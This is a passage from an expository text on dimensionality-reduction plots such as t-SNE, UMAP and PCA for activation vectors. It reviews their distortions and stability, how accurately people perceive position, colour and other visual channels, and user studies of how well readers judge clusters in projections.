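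t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly in a plot of 6,000 handwritten images, without using their labels. Sammon mapping, an older method designed to match distances, partly separated only three. van der Maaten and Hinton also tested a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 available images to compute the affinities. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest dot in the resulting plot was wrong 5.13% of the time, compared with 5.75% when it used all 784 pixel values. The plot therefore preserved the neighbourhoods needed to tell digits apart, even if it distorted distances.

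The size of a t-SNE cluster depends more on how many points it has than on how spread out they are in the data. If an isolated cluster in the data became ten times wider, each σ_i in it would also grow tenfold, and the affinities would hardly change. Direction has no meaning, since rotating the picture leaves every q_ij the same. Distances between clusters are also an unreliable guide to distances in the data. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out tick marks and axis labels, because people tend to use them to measure the plot.

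### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology, but its steps resemble those of t-SNE. UMAP first builds a neighbour graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. In the notation of *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022), the link from i to j has the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that link always has weight 1, however long it is. The algorithm sets σ_i so that the weights from i add up to log₂ k. It then combines the two directions:

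v_ij = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j)

Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 combine to 0.6, the chance that at least one of two independent events with those probabilities happens. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows that the weights are actual probabilities of seeing each link when every point draws its own random distance scale. UMAP's objective treats all the links as independent, which is a convenient simplification because two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other.

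In the picture, the weight between two dots is w_ij = 1 / (1 + a D_ij^(2b)). According to Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, the defaults are a = 1.58 and b = 0.89. These values come from a setting called the minimum distance, 0.1 by default, which controls how tightly dots may pack. UMAP then minimises the cross-entropy

Σ [ v_ij log(v_ij / w_ij) + (1 − v_ij) log((1 − v_ij) / (1 − w_ij)) ]

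The first term pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Applying the second term to every pair would be slow, so UMAP picks one link at a time, moves its two ends closer, and pushes one end away from a few random dots (five by default, according to UMAP's documentation).

UMAP assumes, among other things listed on its project page, that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent. It therefore treats distances in sparse regions as stretched and corrects for this. As a result, a cluster that looks compact in the picture may be diffuse in the data, as with t-SNE. Directions and the distances between clusters have no fixed meaning, and how compact the clusters look depends partly on the minimum distance setting.

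### Attraction, repulsion and where the dots start

In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) showed that t-SNE and UMAP differ mainly in the balance between attraction and repulsion. They kept t-SNE's exaggeration on for the whole run and varied its strength. More attraction represented continuous shapes better, while more repulsion represented separate clusters better and kept more of the true nearest neighbours.

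UMAP's pictures match those of t-SNE with extra attraction, because UMAP repels each point from only a few randomly chosen others, which makes the repulsion much weaker than its cross-entropy formula suggests. ForceAtlas2, a method for drawing networks, has still more attraction. Laplacian eigenmaps are at the high-attraction end of this range, and take their coordinates directly from eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph.

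In the plots by de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP grouped the Wikipedia paragraphs into large, clearly separate topics, while t-SNE split them into smaller ones, such as individual countries. For 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, the first coordinate of the Laplacian eigenmaps followed the age of the tissue, but t-SNE broke this continuous development into clumps. t-SNE at its default settings is therefore risky for activation vectors expected to lie along a ring or a curve, which it may cut into pieces.

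Islam and Fleischer found that attraction in UMAP can push linked dots apart. Each attractive step moves two linked dots towards each other by a multiple of the distance between them. When the dots are already close, this multiple is so large that they pass through each other and end up farther apart than before. With the initial step size, this happens whenever they are less than 1.07 units apart. UMAP gradually shrinks its steps to zero, which removes the problem. When Islam and Fleischer kept the step size constant on the handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours rose from 0.56 to 1.71, and the clusters became fuzzy. The crisp edges of UMAP clusters therefore depend partly on how the step size shrinks.

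The starting positions matter at least as much. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on the digits 100 times from random positions and 100 times from positions set by PCA. They shifted, rotated, reflected and rescaled the results to align them, then measured the remaining difference (the Procrustes distance), which is 0 for identical pictures. It averaged 0.78 between random starts and 0.13 between PCA starts. With random starts, the clusters had similar shapes from run to run but landed in different places. UMAP's attraction fades with distance, so neighbours that start far apart may never come together. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the distance averaged 0.24 between random starts and 0.05 between PCA starts.

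Other settings change the target itself. Perplexity does this in t-SNE by altering the p's before any dot moves. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of a similar setting, λ, in a variant of t-SNE that starts from a neighbour graph. At each point, the variant raises the neighbour probabilities to a power that depends on λ, then rescales them to add up to 1. If λ equals the number of neighbours, the power is zero and all neighbours count equally. A higher λ makes the power negative, which reverses the neighbours' order. For three neighbours with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a λ of about 10.3 gives 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48, so the least similar neighbour has the strongest pull. The same λ can have opposite effects at two points with different numbers of neighbours.

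Wang and colleagues gave every run on a graph the same starting positions to isolate the effect of λ. Across six graphs, some pictures kept changing as λ rose, some soon settled, and one, a network of 19,717 medical papers, barely changed. With random starting positions, the dots moved between runs by about 17 to 27% of the picture's typical radius even when λ stayed the same. Differences between two settings may therefore be mostly due to chance if the starting positions aren't fixed.

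### What t-SNE clusters prove

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) reviews several proofs in favour of t-SNE before giving its own against it. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari proved that if the data form sufficiently well-separated clusters, gradient descent produces a picture that shows them. Their result covers a broad family of cluster shapes, including the normal distribution. George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger published a related proof in 2019. In 2022 Tony Cai and Rong Ma helped to explain why this works by proving that, for large datasets, early exaggeration is equivalent to spectral clustering, an established way of finding groups in a neighbour graph.

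These proofs start from clusters in the data and end with clusters in the picture. Someone looking at a plot has to reason the other way, and Bergam and colleagues show that this is much less safe. Their main argument takes only a line of algebra. Add the same constant C to every squared distance in the data. Each term in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) × exp(−C / 2σ_i²)

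The last factor is the same for every j, so it cancels from the fraction and leaves the probabilities unchanged for any σ_i. The algorithm therefore computes the same widths and affinities, and the set of possible final pictures is the same.

We can build such a dataset by giving each point its own extra coordinate, which is √(C/2) for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

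Suppose two points are 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and 3 apart if they are in different clusters, and there are two clusters. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score here is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and 10.39, which lowers the score to 0.04, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

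Bergam and colleagues proved that every clustered dataset has "impostors" of this kind, with silhouette scores reduced by any chosen factor. They built one for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor show the same distinct clusters and are hard to tell apart, but the clusters are far less separated in the impostor's table of distances.

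This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a wide gap as a sign of strong separation. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which points are neighbours, because the distances in the impostor stay in the same order. The theorem also allows the impostor to have up to 2,637 dimensions, compared with the original 50. Many people run PCA before t-SNE, and PCA discards some of the extra dimensions, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Bergam and colleagues tested this by turning 1,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions in 100 dimensions into impostors of various strengths. Even after PCA, datasets with very different silhouette scores gave similar plots.

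The same cancellation can be useful. Independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and this shared amount cancels out in t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more alike, but the plots changed little and still showed two groups. A t-SNE plot can therefore reveal real groups obscured by noise, but it can also make a negligible difference look large, and readers can't tell which has happened from the plot alone.

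If C is large enough, all the distances become almost equal, so nearly equidistant points can produce any picture that t-SNE can produce. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, which gave strikingly different plots. Activation vectors are usually further from equidistant because their intrinsic dimension is lower.

### Added points and outliers

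A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the average is the nearest neighbour of most points, which reduces their affinity to points in their own group. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. PCA still showed both groups. UMAP was less affected by a single added point, although several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

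This problem also affects real data. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points of this kind halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. An adversary chose these points, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises by accident. Still, it would be sensible to leave averages out of a t-SNE plot of activations, even as landmarks.

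t-SNE hides how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measured this extremity as the gap between the outlier and the other points, divided by the diameter of the other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that in a t-SNE picture of many points this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however remote the outlier is in the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2.

t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, so even a remote point has a substantial total affinity to the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this design because an outlier would otherwise hardly affect the objective and could end up anywhere. But the picture can match that affinity only by placing the outlier near other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE is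 therefore an unreliable way to find a few unusual inputs among activations.

### Whether to use these methods at all

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a 2016 guide, called such plots "tempting to misread". In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) generated 100 random points with three coordinates, each pair of coordinates having a correlation of 0.8, as in the PCA example above. The points form a single elongated cloud, and PCA can show 93% of its variance in two dimensions. UMAP split the cloud into separate pieces and gave a different picture each time Irizarry reran the simulation.

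Irizarry's other example uses genetic data from African American and Puerto Rican people, and samples from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP put the two American populations into two separate clusters. PCA placed them on a continuum between the European and West African samples, as one would expect from their mixed ancestry. De Bodt and colleagues describe the same fault in both UMAP and t-SNE, which may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two.

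Irizarry nevertheless calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration, and mentions that it tends to find the ten groups among the handwritten digits, which no linear projection separates as well. Irizarry objects to presenting the plots as results. De Bodt and colleagues also reject them as evidence for a definite claim, but favour publishing them. They argue that few readers will download a dataset and explore it, whereas a plot lets readers examine the data's structure critically, which can help to verify the results or prompt follow-up studies.

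de Bodt and colleagues also point out that the alternatives can be worse. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to match distances, produced a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics. Across their four datasets, t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours, and PCA and multidimensional scaling were best at preserving distances overall. They recommend looking at several methods side by side and avoiding calculations on the flat coordinates, such as clustering the dots.

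A researcher who sees two groups of inputs in a t-SNE plot can use the original activation vectors to check whether the groups are far apart. But Irizarry is right that papers rarely explain how such a plot relates to the original data, and the theorems of Bergam and colleagues make it hard to defend a claim about the size of a gap using the plot alone.

### Repeated runs and altered data

One precaution is to run the method several times and compare the results. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, did this for 31 datasets with UMAP's default settings. They made 1,000 pictures of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and fewer pictures of each larger dataset. The pictures varied much more for some datasets than for others. For one set of points arranged in circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run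 to run, so two analysts using identical settings could reach different conclusions.

Rerunning a method does not catch every error, however. When they gave UMAP points from a three-dimensional normal distribution, which is a single smooth cloud, it drew dense and sparse patches that do not exist in the distribution. The patches came from chance variation in that particular sample, and they were almost the same in every run. An analyst who reran the method as a check might well conclude that the patches were real.

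For pictures that vary between runs, Nylund and colleagues align all the runs and place each dot at its median position. For pictures that are stable but spurious, they also alter the data before each run by adding random noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false patches without much effect on the usual quality scores. More noise damaged local neighbourhoods but improved several measures of overall arrangement.

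A median picture alone doesn't show how the runs differ, so Nylund and colleagues tried five ways to show this. The simplest colours each dot by how far it moves between runs. Another places several contrasting runs side by side, which is better for seeing whether a cluster splits. The other three draw an ellipse around each dot's usual range, lines that follow its movements, or contours around areas that are dense in most runs. They have not tested whether any of these methods leads people to more accurate conclusions.

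Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, resampled the data points, added noise, and duplicated some of the outliers, then tracked quality scores such as trustworthiness and continuity, which measure false and missing neighbours. t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP, but a high score did not guarantee a stable picture. On the original data for 6,188 cells from a developing worm, t-SNE showed clear branches, each a path along which cells mature. Adding a little noise moved the branches closer together and collapsed some into the centre.

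PCA did worse in one of these tests. Its picture of the worm cells showed several branches, but after Hasan and colleagues duplicated outliers equal to 1% of the data, only one branch remained clear. PCA finds directions of high variance, and distant points contribute heavily to variance. PCA withstood the point that Bergam and colleagues added because that point was at the average and so added no variance in any direction.

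When Hasan and colleagues duplicated outliers, multidimensional scaling unexpectedly improved and showed branches it had previously missed. They suggest that the extra copies gave more weight to sparsely sampled branches. They recommend testing alterations that are plausible for the data at hand, and do not rank the methods in general. For activations, the tests would include at least drawing a fresh sample of inputs. Testing four methods on the worm cells at seven levels of noise or duplication took only about 43 minutes on a laptop.

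## How much the eye can take from position, colour and other channels

Even a stable and accurate projection helps only if people can read it. A screen with a thousand pixels along each side can put a dot in any of a million places and give it any of 16.7 million colours, far more than anyone can tell apart. Psychologists and statisticians have measured how much people take in, usually by showing them one or two simple marks and asking for a judgement.

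### Ranking the channels by accuracy

The best-known ranking of visual channels comes from Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*. From most to least accurate, it runs:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate, unaligned scales
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

Cleveland and McGill tested only part of this list. In one experiment, 51 people looked at bar charts with two marked bars or segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People could compare the positions of the tops when both stood on the same baseline, but had to compare lengths when the segments started at different heights. The typical error, converted back from their logarithmic scale, was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. In a second experiment, it was about 2 points for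 bar charts and 4 for pie charts, which people read mainly by angle.

People also judged position less accurately when the two marks were farther apart horizontally. The heights of two dots at opposite edges of a scatterplot are therefore harder to compare than the heights of two dots close together.

Cleveland and McGill placed shading and saturation at the bottom of the ranking based on older psychology and their own reasoning, since neither experiment included them. *An experiment in graphical perception* later tested six judgements and again found position the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, and finally area.

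Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the 1984 bar-chart experiment with online workers, 50 for each chart. Participants judged length more accurately than those in 1984 had, but they still judged position clearly better than length. Heer and Bostock also added pie charts and circles to test angle and area. Participants judged both less accurately than position, but they judged angle no less accurately than length, contrary to what theory predicted. Only 14 of 3,481 answers named the wrong mark as the smaller.

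The finer distinctions in the ranking are less certain. According to *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a later review by Stewart and Best concluded that the ten channels should be sorted into no more than four ranks.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues gave 105 people a harder task, showing them the full range of a channel and then asking them to estimate the value of a single mark without axes. The typical error was about 9% of the range for the tilt of a line, 11% for length, 12% for curvature, 15% for saturation, 19% for area and 21% for luminance. Random guessing would give an error of about 27%. People judged position along a line about as accurately as tilt. Lee and colleagues suggest that people read angles poorly in pie charts because the area and arc length of each slice interfere with judging its angle. Each person gave only two answers per channel, on an uncalibrated screen, so small differences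 between the colour channels may not be reliable.

All these experiments tested single marks or pairs, whereas people usually look at a scatterplot as a whole. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, argue that channel rankings are poor predictors for this reason. They cite experiments where people looked for the odd one out among several coloured maps of a continuous quantity. When the odd map differed in its overall distribution, people did best with a rainbow scale, a poor choice according to channel rankings. When it differed in a small local feature, they did best with a scale of blues. The channel and the task were the same in both cases, so a channel ranking could not have predicted the reversal.

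The objection is strong for anyone looking for clusters, but it does not weaken the case for position. Cleveland and McGill thought scatterplots were powerful because the directions between dots let people imagine a curve through them. When they drew the same pairs of values as side-by-side bars, people could still read every value by position, but the curve was hard to see. Two numbers should therefore go on the two axes if the relationship between them matters.

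### Naming a value without a reference

Matching a single dot's colour to a remembered legend is what psychologists call absolute identification, in which an observer sees one stimulus at a time from a known set and names it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected the early results and expressed them in bits. Choosing among 2^b equally likely alternatives takes b bits, so choosing among four takes two.

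An observer who names eight equally likely stimuli without error transmits three bits. As the number of stimuli grows, the observer starts to make mistakes, and the information transmitted levels off at the observer's channel capacity. A capacity of b bits is equivalent to identifying 2^b equally likely stimuli perfectly.

| What observers identified | Capacity in bits | Equivalent levels |
|---|---|---|
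| Position along a line | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Hue and saturation, at equal luminance | 3.6 | about 12 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Size | 2.2 to 2.8 | 5 to 7 |
| Tilt of a line | 2.8 to 3.3 | 7 to 10 |
| Curvature of a line | 1.6 to 2.2 | 3 to 5 |

Position conveys the most information, as in the accuracy rankings, but still surprisingly little. When measured, people could name only 24 places for a dot in a square, equivalent to a grid of about five by five. If they could judge horizontal and vertical positions independently, at 3.25 bits each, they would get 6.5 bits and could name 90 places.

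Miller's examples from hearing are evidence against the idea that this limit arises because neighbouring stimuli look or sound too similar. Widening the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 put the tones much further apart but changed the capacity by only a few percent. Someone who could name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another still could not name all ten in a single series.

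The difficulty seems to be matching each stimulus to a remembered scale. Side-by-side comparison does not need one, because both stimuli are present and the observer only has to notice a difference. Miller lists relative judgement as one of the main ways to get around the limit. A colour legend beside the plot or gridlines behind it help for the same reason.

Cleveland and McGill use Weber's law to explain part of the benefit of a frame. Under this law, the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed proportion of the size being judged. Suppose two bars fill 90% and 92% of identical frames. The bars differ by only about 2%, but the empty spaces above them, 10% and 8%, differ by 20%. A viewer who misses the difference between the bars may easily see it in the empty spaces.

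### Three dimensions of colour

Colour is limited to three dimensions because the eye has three types of cone cell, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each cone responds to a weighted total of the light that reaches it, so its response does not reveal which wavelengths it absorbed. A screen can therefore produce most colours with only red, green and blue lights.

Equal steps in the amounts of these lights do not look equal. CIELAB, an international standard colour space, is an attempt to correct this. Its three coordinates are L\* for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* for the balance between red and green, and b\* for the balance between blue and yellow. The difference between two colours is then the ordinary distance between two points:

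ΔE = √( (ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)² )

One unit is meant to be about one just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people reliably detect, often defined as the one they notice half the time. Under ideal conditions, people can therefore distinguish about a hundred steps of lightness between black and white. When they have to name a brightness without comparing it to anything, they can distinguish about five levels.

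Ideal conditions are large, plain patches of colour on a controlled display. Szafir (2018), in *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, measured how well people tell colours apart in scatterplots on ordinary screens. In the main scatterplot test, 72 people decided whether two coloured dots among grey ones were the same colour. The two coloured dots were 125 pixels apart and differed along one axis of CIELAB. The table gives, for four dot sizes, the difference in CIELAB units that people noticed half the time.

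| Dot diameter | Lightness (L\*) | Red–green (a\*) | Blue–yellow (b\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 25 pixels | 5.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 12 pixels | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 6 pixels | 8.4 | 16.1 | 19.5 |

Even the largest dots had to differ in colour by several times CIELAB's nominal threshold before viewers could tell them apart. As the dots shrank from 50 pixels to 6, the lightness threshold rose by about half, while the thresholds on the other two axes more than doubled. Lightness is therefore the safest colour dimension for small dots.

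Two colours that differ by 3 units of lightness and 4 units of red–green have a ΔE of 5, which in theory is five just-noticeable differences. Szafir's method divides the lightness and red–green differences by separate thresholds, which depend on dot size, before combining them. The result is about 0.8 of a just-noticeable difference for 50-pixel dots and 0.44 for 6-pixel dots, so most people would see the two colours as the same at the smaller size.

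Plots of many thousands of activation vectors often use dots smaller than 6 pixels, the smallest size Szafir tested. The formulas fitted to the data give no finite threshold for red–green or blue–yellow differences below about 4 pixels. No dots that small were tested, so this result doesn't show that people see no colour in them. But the measured trend makes it unwise to rely on subtle hue differences between tiny isolated dots. A dense patch of similarly coloured dots may be easier to judge because it covers a larger area.

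### Surrounding colours

The colour around a dot changes how the dot looks, an effect psychologists call simultaneous contrast. A grey dot appears lighter on a dark background than on a light one, and it tends to look slightly greenish on red. Two dots of the same colour can therefore look different if one is inside a dark cluster and the other is alone on a white background.

Szafir used mid-grey for the surrounding dots partly to keep this effect small. Even so, people needed a red–green difference of about 10 units on 12-pixel dots, while an earlier model based on isolated coloured squares predicts 8.4. Szafir suspects that the extra marks made the task harder, although some of the gap may be sampling error. Plots with many strongly coloured dots could require even larger differences.

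### Hue, categories and colour-vision deficiency

Lightness and saturation each run from less to more, but hue does not. Wavelengths have an order, but the two ends of the spectrum, red and violet, look fairly alike, and purples join them to complete a circle. The circle has no lowest point, and green does not look like more than orange. Cleveland and McGill left hue out of their ranking for this reason, and Lee and colleagues left it out of their tests of numerical judgement. Hue does suit cyclic quantities, such as the day of the week.

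A rainbow scale also creates visible bands. People divide its smooth changes into named colours such as red, green and blue, and may take the boundaries between these colours for boundaries in the data. But Reda and colleagues argue that the bands can help people compare whole distributions, much as the bins of a histogram do. In a plot of activations, the bands could help someone compare two layers, but they could mislead someone deciding whether a single cloud of points has separate groups.

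Hue is better suited to categories. By Miller's figures, people can identify eight or nine hues, or about 11 to 15 colours of equal luminance when saturation also varies. These limits apply to identifying one colour at a time, but in a practical palette each colour must also be easy to find among the others. *Choosing Effective Colours for Data Visualization* examines what makes a colour easy to find and how many colours people can identify at once.

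Earlier findings suggested that lightness matters as well as hue, so Tseng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reason to question the usual advice to make the hues in a palette as different as possible. In *Revisiting Categorical Color Perception in Scatterplots*, they asked people to judge the average values of coloured classes, using five families of palettes that included single-hue and multi-hue ones. Other work on scatterplots has found that people make more mistakes as the number of colour categories rises. No experiment has established an exact cut-off, but a plot with more than eight or ten colours should probably have labels on the clusters as well. With twenty colours, readers would have to check the legend repeatedly and would still confuse some of the colours.

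About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have a red–green colour-vision deficiency, and the rates are lower in most other populations. In these people the long- or middle-wavelength cones are missing or have an altered sensitivity, so they see less difference between red and green, or none. Szafir screened participants for colour-vision deficiencies, so the thresholds above do not apply to these readers. They can distinguish more of the colours in a palette that varies in lightness, or runs between blue and yellow, than in one that runs from red to green at equal lightness.

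### Integral and separable channels

Two channels may each work well alone but interfere when a mark uses both. The psychologist Wendell Garner called two channels separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, and integral if they tend to perceive the combination as a whole. The width and height of a rectangle are integral, because people see a shape or an area. The colour and position of a dot are largely separable.

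Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026), in *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps*, describe three ways to test this:

- Observers group stimuli as they see fit. If they match items on one dimension, the dimensions are separable, and if they match on overall similarity, the dimensions are integral.
- Observers sort stimuli quickly by one dimension while the other varies. Integral dimensions interfere with each other, and separable ones hardly do.
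- Both dimensions show the same information. This often helps when they are integral, but makes little difference when they are separable.

Hue, saturation and brightness are integral dimensions. *Processing Integral Dimensions* argues that they are real psychological dimensions, but that people usually process them as a whole and only occasionally separate them. Lee and colleagues found that varying luminance raised the typical error in judging saturation from 15% to 22% of the range, while varying saturation hardly changed judgements of luminance.

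The amounts of red, green and blue light are even harder to recover, because people do not see these amounts directly. Red and green light at full strength make yellow, which does not look like a mixture of red and green. The three lights also contribute very unequally to lightness. On a standard screen, full green alone has an L\* of about 88, full red 53 and full blue 32. If three numbers from an activation vector are assigned to red, green and blue, a reader cannot look at a dull orange dot and work out the three values. The number assigned to green will also have the largest effect on the lightness of the plot, even if it is the least important of the three.

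However, a reader may not need the separate values. Dots with similar triples get similar colours, so groups can show up as patches of colour even if the reader can't tell which number separates them. Ware and Beatty (1988), in *Using Color Dimensions to Display Data Dimensions*, compared how well people could resolve clusters in colour and in space, and concluded that colour is an effective extension of space. They also found poor resolution in a few directions, so they recommended several views of the same data. Colour can therefore help show groups of activation vectors, even if readers can't read a value from each hue.

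Position and colour usually appear near the separable end of the scale, though Talkad Sukumar and colleagues point out that much of this scale comes from expert judgement rather than systematic tests. A dot's position also unavoidably affects how it looks, because it determines which colours surround the dot. But a reader can still see where the red dots are without first having to separate colour from position, which is enough for most purposes.

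### Size, shape and faces

Size is a weak channel for exact values. Lee and colleagues found that people compress differences in size, judging a value close to the true area, as a fraction of the maximum, raised to the power 0.42. By that formula, people would judge a square with a quarter of the maximum area to be 56% of the maximum. Its sides are half as long as those of the largest square, so people may be judging side length instead of area. Heer and Bostock's results also suggest this. People compared two squares less accurately than other rectangles, and judging by side length causes the greatest error with squares. Size does attract attention, however. When Lee and colleagues showed people marks for a tenth of a second, they spotted an odd mark most often when it differed in area.

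Size also interferes with other channels. When area varied, the typical error in judging a line's tilt rose from 9% of the range to 27%, no better than guessing. Varying dot size makes colours harder to compare, because smaller dots need larger colour differences to be told apart.

Shape, like hue, has no natural order and suits categories. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues tested shape with maps of 11 western US states, each with one symbol that showed two variables at three levels. Participants had to find the state with the highest value of one variable while ignoring the other. They were fastest and most accurate when the symbols combined colour and shape, and worst with size and orientation. The results also depended on which channel showed the variable they were searching. Squares were especially hard to pick out. Smart and Szafir found that shape biases how people see both size and colour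 in scatterplots (*Measuring the Separability of Shape, Size, and Color in Scatterplots*).

Symbols can combine many more channels. In 1973 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each data point as a cartoon face, with one number controlling the width of the mouth, another the slant of the eyebrows, and so on. Faces are appealing because people are good at recognising them. Miller mentions that most people can identify several hundred, far more than the number of levels they can tell apart on any single channel.

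A reader can recognise a face without being able to read the numbers it encodes. Cleveland and McGill list five kinds of judgement needed to read those numbers: position on unaligned scales, length, direction, area and curvature. They also point out that faces do not show the relationship between two variables directly, as a scatterplot does. They conclude that faces reveal little about the geometry of a cloud of points, and that flat projections are more useful. Thousands of faces also will not fit on a screen without overlapping.

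A drawing can also use several channels to show the same number. In one of Miller's examples, observers transmitted 4.1 bits when size, brightness and hue varied together, compared with an average of 2.7 when each varied alone. This raised the number of levels they could distinguish from about six or seven to 17. When one number is important, showing it in several channels may be more useful than adding two others that readers can barely make out.

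### What a reader gets from one coloured dot

Miller's figures allow a rough estimate of how much information one coloured dot conveys. Suppose a reader with normal colour vision sees a single dot in a flat plot without gridlines, and has to name its position and colour without comparing it to anything else. Assume the dot is large enough for its colour to be clear, and that position and colour do not interfere with each other.

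Position gives 4.6 bits, or about 24 places, and hue and saturation together give 3.6 bits, or about 12 colours. The total is 8.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 290 dots.

Brightness would add another 2.3 bits if people could judge it independently of hue and saturation, but people perceive the three together. In Miller's examples of paired attributes, the second attribute added only about 20 to 40% of the information it gave alone. At that rate, brightness adds 0.5 to 1 bit, bringing the total to about 9 bits, or roughly 500 distinguishable dots.

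That may be too high, because people tend to judge each attribute less accurately as the number of attributes grows. In the one experiment Miller could find with many attributes, listeners judged six properties of a sound and transmitted 7.2 bits in all, or 1.2 bits per property. If the same rate applied to the five dimensions of a coloured dot, the total would be 6 bits, or 64 distinguishable dots.

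A reasonable estimate is therefore that the eye can take 6 to 9 bits from a dot's position and colour. Storing the dot's position on a million-pixel screen and its exact colour takes about 44 bits. By the higher estimate, colour adds almost as much as position for telling dots apart, though it is much worse at showing order or exact values. Colour would add less with 6-pixel dots or for a reader with a red–green deficiency.

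The same reader can see much finer differences between two neighbouring dots, and can hover over a dot to read its exact values. The limit matters most when readers must look up a colour in a legend, remember it and recognise it on the other side of the screen.

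## How accurately people read projection plots

People usually look at a projection plot as a whole rather than looking up single points. They judge how many groups it has, which group a point belongs to, which groups are close together and which is most tightly packed. They can be wrong because the projection misplaced the points or because they misread the plot. Most user studies measure these two kinds of error together.

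### Four tasks and twelve methods

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested 60 people, nearly all of them graduate students. They used eight labelled datasets with 151 to 1,083 points, 7 to 194 dimensions and 3 to 8 classes, and drew each dataset with 12 projection methods. The dots were grey, so people had to judge clusters by position alone. In each task, people drew a loop around the dots they wanted to select:

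- every well-separated cluster
- the cluster containing a dot marked in red
- the cluster nearest to one marked in red
- the densest cluster

Xia and colleagues took the correct answers from the original data and the class labels. Precision here is the share of selected dots that belong to the correct class, and recall is the share of that class's dots that the person selected.

| Task | Most precise method | Its precision | Average precision, all methods | Average recall, all methods |
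|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find clusters | UMAP | 89% | 69% | 67% |
| Judge membership | UMAP | 86% | 67% | 74% |
| Compare distances | UMAP | 44% | 32% | 60% |
| Compare densities | t-SNLE | 41% | 29% | 46% |

t-SNE came a close second in the first two tasks, with a precision of 85% in both. UMAP was also quick to read. People took about 14 seconds to find the clusters and 4 seconds to judge membership.

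The results for distance were less clear. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the data table as a product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. It was almost as precise as UMAP and had a higher recall, 75% compared with 54%. PCA had a precision of 39% and a recall of 74%. For density, the most precise method was t-SNLE, a version of t-SNE restricted to linear projections. PCA was third, with a precision of 34%.

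Average precision across all methods was low, at 32% for distance and 29% for density. Someone who selected exactly one class at random would average about 28% and 21%, given the number of classes in each dataset.

Recall is higher, but people can raise it without any skill by drawing a large loop. Selecting every dot on the screen gives perfect recall. When a projection merges several classes into one clump, people select the whole clump, which lowers precision and raises recall. Overlapping classes may therefore explain some of the high recall for NMF and PCA.

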